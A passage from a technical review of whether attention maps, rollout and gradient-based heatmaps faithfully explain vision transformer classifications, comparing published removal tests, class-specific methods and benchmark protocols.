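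Setting the registers to zero greatly harmed performance, but giving each photograph the registers of a different one made almost no difference. The models therefore needed registers with normal-looking contents, largely regardless of which image they came from. Replacing the class token with its average reduced accuracy to 0.1%, so the test can detect a token whose content matters. Parodi and colleagues used frozen models with simple classifiers on top, but a model trained further for a particular task might use its registers differently.

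The comparison is also a reason for caution about other experiments that switch tokens off. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, switched off features of the registers and of high-norm patches in small DINOv2 models. The similarity of the final patch vectors to the original ones fell by 48% when register features were switched off and by 0.3% when patch features were. This difference may not mean that high-norm patches are unimportant, because switching off the five least active of a register's features did almost as much damage as switching off the five most active, which suggests that the damage came from general disruption. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found no real high-norm tokens in the small DINOv2 model.

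An attention sink is a token that attracts disproportionate attention from many others. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) leaves open whether a sink passes on information or suppresses it, and measurements support both possibilities. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined models that answer questions about images. In most model families with sinks, the sink patches took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output vector's length, and removing their contribution barely changed its direction. In Gemma-4, however, the sinks had value vectors of ordinary size and supplied most of the output, and removing them changed its direction drastically.

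Multiplying weights by values would correct the map in the first case but leave the sinks bright in Gemma-4. The Gemma-4 map would correctly show which token mattered, but that token might no longer represent its patch. *DEX-AR* (2026) uses gradients for a similar purpose and finds that some high-attention background patches have a negligible gradient for the word the model is about to produce.

### When weights and contributions agree

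Defenders of attention can reply that most of these failures involve special tokens or the way people combine layers. Kobayashi and colleagues' figures support the point about special tokens, since the value vectors of ordinary words differed only moderately in length. If the same holds for a ViT with registers, and the tokens are still local, a patch with ten times the attention of another will usually have the larger weighted value vector too, though that vector may not favour the predicted class.

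Mehri and colleagues provide evidence on combining layers by testing attention and several methods that decompose a model's vectors into parts from each input token. They used two ViTs that classify ImageNet photographs and one that classifies bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. They removed tokens entirely, rather than painting over patches, and preserved the positions of the remaining tokens.

Most of the decomposition methods came from research on text and used rollout to combine layers. They did worse than the best existing methods for ViTs, although they take more of the model into account than attention does. Rollout multiplies many small numbers, so the result can shrink almost to zero. ALTI, one of these methods, produced nearly blank maps on ViT-Base and scored worse than a random order, but did well on another model.

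Mehri and colleagues therefore started each method at different layers and added up the resulting maps. Their SkipPLUS version leaves out the first half of the network, because maps that reached back to the early layers were noisy. Of the ways they tried to use plain attention, this also worked best. Some of rollout's errors therefore come from multiplying the layers together, and the attention weights contain more useful information than rollout's maps suggest.

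Skipping the first half of the network treats a token in the middle as if it still represented its own patch. If the tokens had already lost that connection through mixing, the maps should have become less faithful, but they improved. So the tokens in these three models probably remained fairly local halfway through. This evidence is indirect and doesn't apply to the last layer.

The best results overall came from combining SkipPLUS with DecompX, which tracks each input token's contribution to every vector, through to the class score. The one exception was the insertion tests on one of the two photograph classifiers, where a method that multiplies attention by the input and its gradient was competitive. Mehri and colleagues improved plain attention by combining its layers differently, but accounting for more of the computation still worked better.

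*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) gives another such account by holding the attention weights, the normalisation and the on-off pattern of the MLPs fixed at their values for a given image. Apart from constant terms, the ViT then reduces to one linear map from pixels to class score, in which attention is one factor among several. In the three-patch example, this would give contributions of 0.07, 0.60 and −0.20, leaving out the second part of the gradient, which describes how the weights would change.

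Even these maps contain grid-like patterns from the patches and attention, so Wróbel and colleagues average the maps over slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image. The averaged maps are steadier and easier to read. But the researchers acknowledge that the patterns they remove contribute to the model's behaviour, so the averaged map is no longer a complete account of how the model computed this score.

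One way to check a last-layer map is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector. In ViT-B/16, computing these lengths for the whole layer takes only about 151,000 multiply-adds, as many as recomputing the class token's attention. If the map hardly changes, differences in length are not distorting it. If a bright spot on an empty wall disappears, it was probably a sink with a short value vector. If the spot stays, the token may be storing information from elsewhere in the picture, and the map cannot show where that information came from.

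## Can a map that ignores the class explain the choice of class?

Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and a ViT classifies it as "dog", with "cat" a close second. The last-layer attention map is bright on both animals, and it is the same map whether someone asks why the model chose "dog" or why it didn't choose "cat". The classes first enter the calculation in the classifier, where the model multiplies the class token's final vector by a separate set of learned numbers for each class. Last-layer attention and rollout use only values computed before that step, so neither map depends on which class someone asks about.

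The example below, with invented numbers, simplifies the photograph to three patches and the model to its last layer. As before, a patch's contribution to a class score is its attention weight times the effect of its value on that score.

| Patch | Attention weight | Effect of its value on "dog", "cat" | Contribution to "dog" | Contribution to "cat" | "Dog" minus "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
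| Dog's face | 0.35 | 4, −2 | 1.40 | −0.70 | 2.10 |
| Cat's face | 0.40 | −1, 3 | −0.40 | 1.20 | −1.60 |
| Sofa | 0.25 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | – | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The cat's face is the brightest patch on the map, although it lowered the score of the class the model chose. The attention weight shows that the class token took in a lot of content from that patch. It can't show that the content counted for "cat" and against "dog", because softmax weights are never negative, and rollout only averages, adds and multiplies them. The sofa is the darkest of the three patches, yet it made no difference to the choice between the animals, so dark patches don't indicate evidence against the class either.

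### One map for every class

*Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021) contains an unintended example of the problem. It prints one attention map per photograph, alongside every class the model gave a probability above 10%. For one photograph, the bright areas cover a racket and a tennis ball, and viewers have to use their own knowledge of these objects to match each area to a class.

An ordinary ViT's last-layer attention map ignores the class because the model has only one class token, so each head has a single row of weights for all classes. Attention can be made class-specific. *Augmenting Convolutional networks with attention-based aggregation* (2021) replaced the final averaging step of a convolutional network with an attention layer, then adapted that layer to give a separate attention map for each class.

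If the classifier sits on top of a frozen model, a map computed inside that model does not depend on the task. *GeoSEAN* (2026) predicts which Southeast Asian country a photograph comes from, using a small network on top of a frozen CLIP image encoder, and computes rollout inside the encoder. The map would be the same if the small network had learned to tell day from night or had learned nothing. The paper therefore interprets its maps as spatial emphasis within CLIP's representation, not as reasons for the predicted country.

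*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) objects to heatmaps more broadly, arguing that knowing where a network looks is not enough to know what it does with that part of the image. Its example is a photograph of a dog with nearly identical maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". It also criticises researchers for showing only the map for the correct class, since identical maps would look just as convincing if the model were always wrong. Methods that use the class score can fail in this way too, because many of them highlight edges whatever the class. Last-layer attention and rollout always give the same map for every class, because they ignore the class.

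### Does the brightest region support the answer?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often an explanation gets the direction of an effect wrong. They removed the input with the largest absolute weight and recorded the change in the model's confidence in its answer. Removing an input with a positive weight should lower the confidence, so they counted a rise as a violation. Attention weights are always positive, so every rise after removing the input with the most attention was a violation.

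The test predates most work on explaining ViTs. Its models were transformers that answered questions about photographs, with image regions from an object detector as tokens, and none was a ViT classifier. Raw attention failed the test in 45% of cases and rollout in 43%, compared with 47% for random explanations. A method that multiplies attention by its gradient across the layers failed in 21%.

Attention was more informative than the 45% suggests. Removing the inputs with the most attention lowered these models' confidence by 0.136 on average, compared with 0.028 for random inputs. The test counts a rise of 0.001 the same as a rise of 0.5, so many of the violations may have been tiny. Some may also have occurred because removing an input redistributes attention, as when removing patch A raised the score in the earlier three-patch example. The test would have counted that rise as a violation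 even for a method that correctly reported A's small positive contribution.

A further experiment by Liu and colleagues separates the missing sign from other errors. On questions about photographs, they multiplied attention by different parts of its gradient:

| Explanation | Violations |
|---|---|
| Attention alone | 40% |
| Attention times the sign of the gradient | 27% |
| Attention times the size of the gradient | 25% |
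| Attention times the full gradient | 6% |

The size of the gradient helped about as much as its sign, even though size does not show whether an input counts for or against the class. Attention therefore failed partly because it could not mark opposing evidence and partly because it ranked the wrong input as most important.

### Keeping the negative evidence

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) introduces BiCAM, which keeps evidence for and against a class in the same map. It needs one forward and one backward pass. BiCAM computes αᵢ(g · vᵢ), the attention weight times the effect of the patch's value on the chosen class score, in each head of the last eight layers of ViT-B/16, then sums the results over heads and layers. Most earlier methods set negative products to zero at some point, but BiCAM never does. In the paper's example of an elephant and a zebra, the map for the elephant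 class shows the elephant in red for support and the zebra in blue for opposition. The colours swap in the map for the zebra class.

A blue patch lowers the class score under a very small change in the model's internal vectors. Su and Luo warn that this does not mean the score would rise if the patch were absent. To smooth the map, BiCAM also halves the match scores before the softmax, which departs slightly from the model's own calculation. A patch that gets four times as much attention as another in the model gets only twice as much in the heatmap.

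The faithfulness test set the 196 patches to zero one at a time, once from darkest to brightest on the map and once in reverse, and measured the area under each curve. The score is the first area minus the second, so higher is better. The images came from VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday photographs, and each contained objects of two classes.

| Heatmap | ImageNet | VOC, two classes | COCO, two classes |
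|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| LRP-based method | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AG-CAM | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| BiCAM | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Rollout scored 0.11 lower than BiCAM on ImageNet, where most photographs have one main object, and 0.31 lower on the VOC images. Most of the VOC gap came from removing the brightest patches first, which gave an area under the curve of 0.71 for rollout and 0.47 for BiCAM. Removing the darkest patches first gave closer areas, 0.86 for rollout and 0.93 for BiCAM. One would expect this pattern from a map that separates objects from the background but doesn't show which object belongs to the class.

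The comparison does not isolate the effect of the class, because BiCAM also uses the value vectors, skips the first four layers and adds layers instead of multiplying them.

The negative evidence seems to have contributed little to BiCAM's scores. AG-CAM also weights attention by class gradients but produces only positive values, and it came within 0.04 of BiCAM on all three datasets. Most of the gap between rollout and BiCAM therefore doesn't depend on keeping the negative values.

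Su and Luo also seem to have chosen BiCAM's settings by how well the map matched the objects. On VOC, using all twelve layers gave a faithfulness score of 0.47, and smoothing the attention more strongly gave 0.49, both better than the 0.46 of the published settings. But the maps from these variants were less plausible, because they overlapped less with the objects that people had outlined.

The blue regions overlapped with the outlines of the other objects in the picture with a Jaccard similarity of 0.26 on VOC and 0.11 on COCO, compared with 0.37 and 0.30 for the red regions and the target objects. Part of this difference is expected, because another object doesn't necessarily count against the class. A ball, for example, may well make "dog" more likely.

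Negative evidence also appears harder to confirm in removal tests. *AtomEx* (2026) explains a ViT with a scorecard that adds or subtracts points for groups of image regions. Its test deletes a group and compares the effect with that of a control, which deletes the same shape elsewhere in the image. For "beagle" and "school bus", 66% and 63% of the positive groups had a larger effect than their controls. Only 51% to 61% of the negative groups did, against 50% expected by chance. The paper therefore treats the negative signs as properties of the scorecard, not as confirmed properties of the ViT.

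### Making last-layer attention depend on the class

Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, proposed a method, CDAM, that changes only the last-layer map. It runs the backward pass from the class score to the tokens that enter the last attention layer and stops there. Each patch's score is the dot product of its token tᵢ with the gradient of the class score f:

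Sᵢ = tᵢ · ∂f/∂tᵢ

The score can be positive or negative. Brocki and colleagues noticed that it was always zero where the attention weight was zero, so CDAM keeps the sharp outlines of a good attention map. They had no theoretical explanation for this, but the softmax provides one. For a single head, leaving out constant terms, the score works out as

Sᵢ = αᵢ[uᵢ + mᵢ(uᵢ − ū)]

where uᵢ is the effect of the patch's value on the class score, ū is the average of these effects weighted by attention, and mᵢ is the patch's match score. The first part is the patch's contribution, as in the table for the dog and the cat. The second part describes how the patch's own attention weight would change. Both contain αᵢ as a factor.

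They tested CDAM on a DINO model with 8-pixel patches and a linear classifier, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with objects of more than one class. They blurred pixels from least to most important, then in the opposite order, and used the area between the two class-score curves as the fidelity score. They then repeated the test using the heatmap for another class in the same photograph, but still measured the first class's score. If the maps are specific to their class, the other class's map should do much worse. The last column uses a separate set of 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. Higher values are better in every column.

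| Heatmap | Several objects, right class | Right class minus wrong class | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 393 | 0 | 771 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 643 | 293 | 957 |
| Grad-CAM | 643 | 681 | 733 |
| CDAM | 632 | 739 | 623 |
| Smooth CDAM | 827 | 823 | 890 |

Smooth CDAM averages 50 maps, each made after adding a little noise to the tokens. Attention's zero follows from its construction, because its map is the same for every class. Gradient-weighted rollout is supposed to be class-specific, but it kept more than half of its score when given the map for the wrong class, falling from 643 to 350. CDAM's score fell from 632 to −107 in the same test, so its map for one class ranked the evidence for the other class partly in reverse order.

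On random photographs, however, plain attention beat CDAM by 771 to 623. A second test hid random squares and correlated the change in the score with the importance the map gave to the hidden area. CDAM did better on this test (11.3 vs. 9.1). When there is only one object to find, a class gradient may add as much noise as information. CDAM also explains only the last layer and the classifier, where a token may no longer represent its patch.

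Signs are most clearly useful when all the outputs concern the same object. Brocki and colleagues trained a ViT to estimate eight properties of lung nodules in scans, including diameter and margin quality. Its last-layer attention gives the same map for all eight. The CDAM map for the margin was positive at the nodule's edge and negative in its body, while the map for the diameter was positive in the body. These maps look sensible, but Brocki and colleagues did not run removal tests on the lung model.

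### Taking the class away from gradient methods

If class-specific maps do better in removal tests, the reason could be that gradients measure importance better than attention does, or just that the maps are made for the class whose score the test measures. Poolpol and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in their study of breast MRI.

They used 1,022 scans, each of one breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", and kept 116 for testing. A DINOv3 model processed each scan slice by slice, and a second, small transformer combined the slices into a prediction. For last-layer attention and rollout, they computed a map for each slice and weighted it by the second transformer's attention to that slice. The other five methods, Grad-CAM, gradient-weighted rollout, GMAR, Grad-SAM and HiResCAM, use gradients of the final prediction. GMAR weights heads by the size of their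 gradients, and Grad-SAM multiplies attention by its gradient. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies features and gradients position by position instead of averaging the gradients first.

They first compared four ways of hiding patches, using only the class-specific methods. Three replaced the patch with a constant: a value far darker than anything in the scans, one far brighter, or the lowest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the pixels alone and blocks all attention to the patch inside the transformer. These are some of the deletion scores, where lower is better:

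| Order of removal | Very dark | Very bright | Scan's lowest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With very dark patches, every method scored about the same as a random order, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse. The scores are all close to one third, the average probability that a three-class model gives each class if its output no longer depends on the scan. The unnatural patches probably disrupted the model as soon as the first few appeared, wherever they were. Attention masking separated the methods best, and Poolpol and colleagues used it for the rest of the study because it removes a patch completely without adding anything to the image.

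Next they made a class-agnostic version of each gradient method by averaging its maps for the three classes. They used the absolute size of the gradients in these versions so that evidence for one class and evidence against another would both brighten the map.

| Heatmap | Deletion, for one class | Deletion, class averaged out | Insertion, for one class | Insertion, class averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
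| Random order | – | 0.512 | – | 0.505 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 | – | 0.562 |
| Rollout | – | 0.413 | – | 0.565 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.637 | 0.528 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 | 0.525 | 0.539 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 | 0.583 | 0.568 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

Grad-CAM's deletion score was 0.071 better than that of last-layer attention when it was given the class, and 0.068 worse when it was not. Gradient-weighted rollout also did better than plain attention with the class, but only matched it without. In this study, much of the gradient methods' advantage therefore came from the class information, not from a better way of finding important patches.

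The other three gradient methods barely changed when given the class, and even then none of them beat last-layer attention on deletion. Adding the class was not enough by itself, because only two of the five methods used it effectively.

The averaging removes both the class and the sign of the gradient, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the class. Some of Grad-CAM's loss may come from using absolute values, which can brighten patches that Grad-CAM would normally leave dark. Testing the map for a wrong class, as Brocki and colleagues did, would have changed only the class. Poolpol and colleagues don't claim that their averaging is the best possible.

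The model was also weak, classifying 57% of the test scans correctly and recognising only 53% of the malignant ones. Poolpol and colleagues rightly point out that a faithful explanation has to describe the model as it is, right or wrong. But a better model may rely on smaller and more distinct regions, and the methods might then rank differently. The result comes from one model and 116 scans, and needs repeating on a stronger classifier.

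### What the model looked at

Defenders of attention maps can reply that a class-agnostic map answers a different question, which is what parts of the image the model used at all. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that people want answers to several questions about one prediction, such as "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?", and that a map can mislead if nobody says which question it answers. They don't list "What did the model look at?", but adding it is reasonable.

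The reply is strongest for photographs with a single object. In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) used rollout on pictures of birds because each contained one labelled object, so a class-agnostic map could still show the model's spatial focus. They compared ViTs trained first on captions with ViTs trained only on class labels. With both rollout and gradient-weighted rollout, they concluded that the caption-trained models relied less on the background, so they did not need the class gradient to compare where the models focused.

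*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* supports the reply in a similar way. It tested rollout against the probability of the model's predicted class, and on wafer maps rollout had a better deletion score than Grad-CAM did on the three other models. This suggests that an attention map can show the pixels the prediction depended on without using the class, as long as few other pixels receive attention.

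Elisha and colleagues compared rollout with other methods on a question that does involve a choice between classes. In each photograph, they hid the regions that a map marked as the reason for the predicted class over its closest rival, and measured how far the probabilities shifted towards the rival. On ImageNet with ViT-Base, rollout scored 14.7 and the best method scored 20.1. For questions about a whole group of classes, such as "Why dog?", the scores were 30.2 and 39.2. Rollout was therefore 27% below the best score on the first question and 23% below it on the second. The difference between these gaps would probably be larger if rollout's main weakness were that it ignores the class. Rollout also beat a version of Grad-CAM for ViTs on both questions, although Grad-CAM uses the class.

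The reply works less well in medicine, where the competing classes often concern the same spot. "Benign" and "malignant" both describe the lesion, so a map that highlights the lesion fits either diagnosis. If removal tests had shown that the maps were faithful for that model, the map could reassure a doctor that the model used the lesion and not the scanner's mark. It could not show whether the lesion's appearance counted as evidence for or against cancer.

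A program can answer that question by starting the backward pass from the difference between two class scores instead of from one score. This still takes a single backward pass, and the extra computation is negligible if the program corrects only the last layer. For the dog and the cat, the result would be the last column of the first table: 2.10 for the dog's face, −1.60 for the cat's, and 0 for the sofa.

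## What happens when the highlighted patches are removed

Most of the evidence so far for and against attention maps comes from removal tests. But most ViTs train only on complete photographs, so removing patches can change the output because the model loses what they showed or because the resulting image is unlike those it trained on. Researchers handle this problem in different ways, and their choices can change which heatmap scores best.

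### Training a model to accept missing patches

In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) removed random patches from images and measured how far a ViT-Base's predictions moved from those for the complete image. They tried setting patches to zero, replacing them with patches from other images, and masking attention so that no token could draw on the missing ones. With most methods, the predictions changed little while less than a quarter of the patches were missing, but they moved further as more were removed.

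They therefore fine-tuned a copy of the classifier on images with random patches missing, training it to match the original classifier's prediction for the complete image. The number of visible patches varied at random from none to all 196. After fine-tuning, masking attention and zeroing patches worked about equally well, and both worked better than any method without fine-tuning.

However, the test now examines a copy, which may use different evidence from the original. Suppose again that a hospital's classifier relies on the scanner's mark and ignores the lesion. When the mark is hidden, the copy must predict the original's output from what is still visible. Most malignant scans in the training data have the mark, so a malignant-looking lesion suggests that the mark was there, and the copy learns to use the lesion. A removal test on the copy would then attribute some of the output to the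 lesion, although the original classifier never used it.

### Shapley values

Covert and colleagues wanted a copy that handles missing patches so that they could estimate Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint profit fairly among players. Here the players are patches and the profit is the class probability. Imagine revealing the patches of a hidden image one at a time in random order. A patch's Shapley value is the average change in probability when that patch appears:

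φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S with patch i) − v(S)]

where S is the set of patches already visible and v(S) is the model's probability with only those patches. The values of all the patches add up to the difference between the probabilities for the complete image and for the hidden one.

Shapley values can give credit to evidence that appears twice. In the earlier example of a scanner that prints its mark in two corners, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.90 with at least one mark visible and 0.10 with neither. A leave-one-out test gives both marks a score of zero. When the patches appear in random order, whichever mark comes first raises the probability by 0.80 and the other adds nothing. Each mark comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.40.

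Computing exact Shapley values would require running the model on all 2¹⁹⁶ sets of patches, about 10⁵⁹. Covert and colleagues instead trained a second ViT to estimate the values in one forward pass. For random sets of visible patches, they trained it to bring the sum of the estimated values close to the measured change in probability, which required no exact Shapley values. The estimates were about as accurate as those from a sampling method that ran the model 120,000 times per image.

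They compared heatmaps on photographs from ten ImageNet classes and on X-rays of bones and joints, using the fine-tuned copy and attention masking. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

| Heatmap | Deletion, photographs | Insertion, photographs | Deletion, X-rays | Insertion, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.847 | 0.849 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.793 | 0.962 | 0.592 | 0.890 |
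| Rollout | 0.880 | 0.938 | 0.692 | 0.845 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.779 | 0.967 | 0.551 | 0.900 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.917 | 0.969 | 0.694 | 0.926 |
| RISE | 0.860 | 0.977 | 0.573 | 0.957 |
| Learned Shapley values | 0.691 | 0.985 | 0.307 | 0.971 |

When patches were removed in random order, the deletion score was 0.951, which means the model stayed confident until nearly all of them were gone. The objects in these photographs are large, and a few pieces are enough to tell ten classes apart. On the same photographs, the learned Shapley values improved on the random order. Last-layer attention achieved 61% of that improvement, and rollout achieved 27%.

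Rollout was clearly better than a random order on deletion but no better on insertion. A random order is hard to beat on insertion because randomly chosen patches come from all over the picture and soon include a piece of any large object. RISE had a better insertion score on the photographs than last-layer attention but a worse deletion score.

The learned Shapley values had an advantage in the deletion test because the second ViT was trained to predict how this same copy responds to hidden patches. Covert and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a separately trained classifier, and the Shapley values still did best. The Shapley values did worse than several other methods when the researchers trained a new classifier on images that already lacked the highlighted patches. But such a classifier can learn to recognize an object, such as a bird, from the shape of the missing area. When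 the researchers retrained the classifier without position embeddings, so that it could not tell where patches were missing, removing the patches with the highest Shapley values again lowered accuracy fastest, at least for small numbers of patches.

### Removing one group at a time

A deletion test removes the patches that are darkest on the attention map only after all the brighter ones, so it never measures what they contribute to an otherwise complete image. It also uses only the order of the patches, not how much brighter one is than another. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure called SaCo (Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient) to address both problems.

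SaCo sorts the pixels by brightness on the heatmap and divides them into equal groups, usually ten. It replaces one group at a time with the image's average colour, leaving the other groups intact, and records how far the model's confidence falls. It then compares every pair of groups. If replacing the brighter group lowers confidence at least as much as replacing the dimmer one, SaCo adds the difference in their brightness to a total. Otherwise, it subtracts the difference. Dividing the total by the sum of all the differences gives a score between −1 and 1.

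Here is an invented example with three groups:

| Group | Total brightness on the heatmap | Drop in confidence when hidden alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A is brighter than B but has a smaller effect, so that pair subtracts 0.30. The other two pairs are in the right order, so A and C add 0.50, and B and C add 0.20. The score is (−0.30 + 0.50 + 0.20)/1.00 = 0.40. If hiding A had lowered the confidence by 0.39 instead of 0.10, the score would still be 0.40, because SaCo doesn't measure how much the effects differ. The score does depend on the heatmap's contrast. Squaring the three brightness values keeps the groups in the same order but lowers the score to 0.23.

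Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over three ViTs that classify ImageNet photographs. In the table, ATTCAT is another method that uses attention.

| Heatmap | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Last-layer attention times gradient | – | 0.378 | – |
| Attention times gradient, all layers | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
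| ATTCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |

With ten groups, multiplying last-layer attention by its gradient doubled its score, while combining the layers without the gradient raised it by only a third. Results also depend heavily on the number of groups. ATTCAT scored slightly below last-layer attention with five groups but almost matched the best method with twenty.

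Random heatmaps scored close to zero on SaCo, as they should. But on older measures, which remove pixels cumulatively, they sometimes scored better than established methods, including the one by Chefer and colleagues. In one example, removing the top 30% of pixels from a photograph of a linnet lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9, whether the pixels were ranked by a good heatmap or a random one.

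Part of this problem probably comes from the random baseline. Wu and colleagues gave every pixel its own random value, so removing 30% of the pixels removes dozens of scattered pixels from every patch. Covert and colleagues removed whole patches at random from a model trained to handle missing patches, and the model stayed confident. Removing pixels in random order can be far more destructive than removing patches in random order, so a heatmap that does worse than the random pixel baseline may still be informative.

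SaCo has the same problem with duplicate evidence as a leave-one-out test, unless the scanner's two marks happen to fall into the same group.

### Thirteen methods on the same photographs

The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues is less favourable to rollout than the other studies are. They tested 13 methods on eight models with the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows six of the methods on ViT-B/16.

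| Heatmap | Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Brightest pixel inside the object's box | Sensitivity to small changes (lower is more stable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.089 | −0.006 | 73% | 0.186 |
| Occlusion | 0.079 | 0.001 | 76% | 0.995 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.013 | −0.001 | 93% | 1.939 |
| AttnLRP | −0.025 | −0.009 | 83% | 0.926 |
| LIME | −0.051 | −0.014 | 87% | 1.677 |
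| Rollout | −0.120 | −0.023 | 64% | 0.090 |

The faithfulness estimate hides parts of the image step by step and compares each part's importance on the map with the change in the model's output. Rollout scored lowest on this measure of the 13 methods. The brightest pixel on its map was inside the box around the object in 64% of photographs, barely more than the 61% for a random pixel. Rollout was the most stable method.

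The low faithfulness estimate is only weak evidence against rollout, because it comes from one run on one model and the measure gave inconsistent results. Grad-CAM, for example, scored 0.229 on a convolutional network and −0.093 on one of the transformers. Across the eight models, the differences between methods were no longer statistically significant after correction for testing five measures (p = 0.055), a result Nishankar and colleagues call inconclusive. The significance tests left out rollout and AttnLRP because neither works on all eight models.

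The methods did not differ significantly on faithfulness correlation (p = 0.57). This metric hides a random set of 224 features, adds up their importance on the map, and records the change in the model's output. It repeats this 20 times, then correlates the importance totals with the output changes. If the features are single pixels, each set is scattered across the photograph and covers less than half a percent of it, so hiding it would hardly affect the model.

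Twenty repetitions are also very few. The correlation between two unrelated lists of 20 numbers varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23, and Nishankar and colleagues measured standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25 across photographs, so the score for a single photograph is almost entirely noise. They used fewer repetitions than the software's default of 100 to save computation, and they limit their conclusion to these settings.

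Covert and colleagues used a similar correlation but hid sets of patches of all sizes rather than one fixed size. On their photographs, nine of eleven heatmaps, including last-layer attention and rollout, scored between 0.68 and 0.71, whereas the fixed-size version gives scores near 0. A larger set has a higher total on any map without negative values, and hiding it usually changes the prediction more. Almost any such map would therefore get a high correlation, which probably explains these scores. Neither version helps much in judging which heatmap is more faithful.

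Stassin and colleagues compared measures of the faithfulness and other qualities of explanations on ViT-B/16 and found little agreement, even between measures meant to assess the same quality. They argue that there is no sound basis for averaging such measures into one score.

### Why the test changes the ranking

Results can depend on what replaces the removed patches. Rollout no longer ranked first on wafer maps when Jia and colleagues blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero. In the MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, very dark patches made every method look random.

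Schinagl and colleagues scored the same heatmaps for ViT-B/16 under two protocols. Their own protocol used all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and averaged the results for black, grey and blurred replacements. The other, from the developers of MDA (the slow search for the best patch ranking), used 5,000 photographs that the model classified with high confidence. It used black for deletion and a blur adapted to each photograph for insertion. TIS and ViT-CX are two other perturbation methods. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

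| Heatmap | All photographs, three replacements | MDA's photographs and replacements |
|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.496 | 0.565 |
| MDA | 0.456 | 0.624 |
| ViT-CX | 0.396 | 0.486 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.212 | 0.496 |

MDA beat TIS only under the protocol of MDA's developers. Grad-CAM was far behind ViT-CX under one protocol but slightly ahead under another. The protocols differed in both the photographs and what replaced the removed patches, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the reversals.

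A good deletion score can also come from disrupting the model instead of removing evidence. Schinagl and colleagues warn that training their explainer on these scores pixel by pixel would have rewarded patterns that exploit weaknesses specific to the model. They therefore ranked larger regions during training and varied the size and position of the grid. An attention heatmap isn't trained on the score, but blacking out its bright pixels may still create a pattern that happens to disrupt the model more or less.

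Poolpol and colleagues preferred masking attention because it avoids unnatural colours. It is still not neutral, because the other patches then receive more attention.

Even with perfect removal, deletion and insertion would measure different things. A map that highlights only one of the scanner's two marks gets an excellent insertion score, because one mark is enough for the prediction. Its deletion score is poor, because the prediction holds until the other mark is removed too. A map therefore scores well on insertion if it highlights enough evidence for the prediction, but scores well on deletion only if it highlights all of it. Insertion may be enough for a doctor who wants to know whether the model used the lesion, but an auditor searching for shortcuts needs deletion.

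Planting the evidence avoids some of these problems, because the researchers then know what a faithful map should highlight. Schinagl and colleagues added a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on them. The fine-tuned model correctly classified every photograph of sunglasses with the circle. Their explainer, which had been trained on the original model, at first highlighted ordinary features of the sunglasses. After they adjusted the explainer to the fine-tuned model for a few steps, it highlighted the circle. They show this only in examples and only for their own explainer, but the same test would work for attention maps. However, a method might find a conspicuous circle and still miss subtler evidence.

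### Stable maps and faithful maps

Some researchers count stability as part of faithfulness. *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing each pixel by at most 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, could move a ViT's attention to the wrong part of the picture. An algorithm chose these changes to harm the prediction, using the model's gradients.

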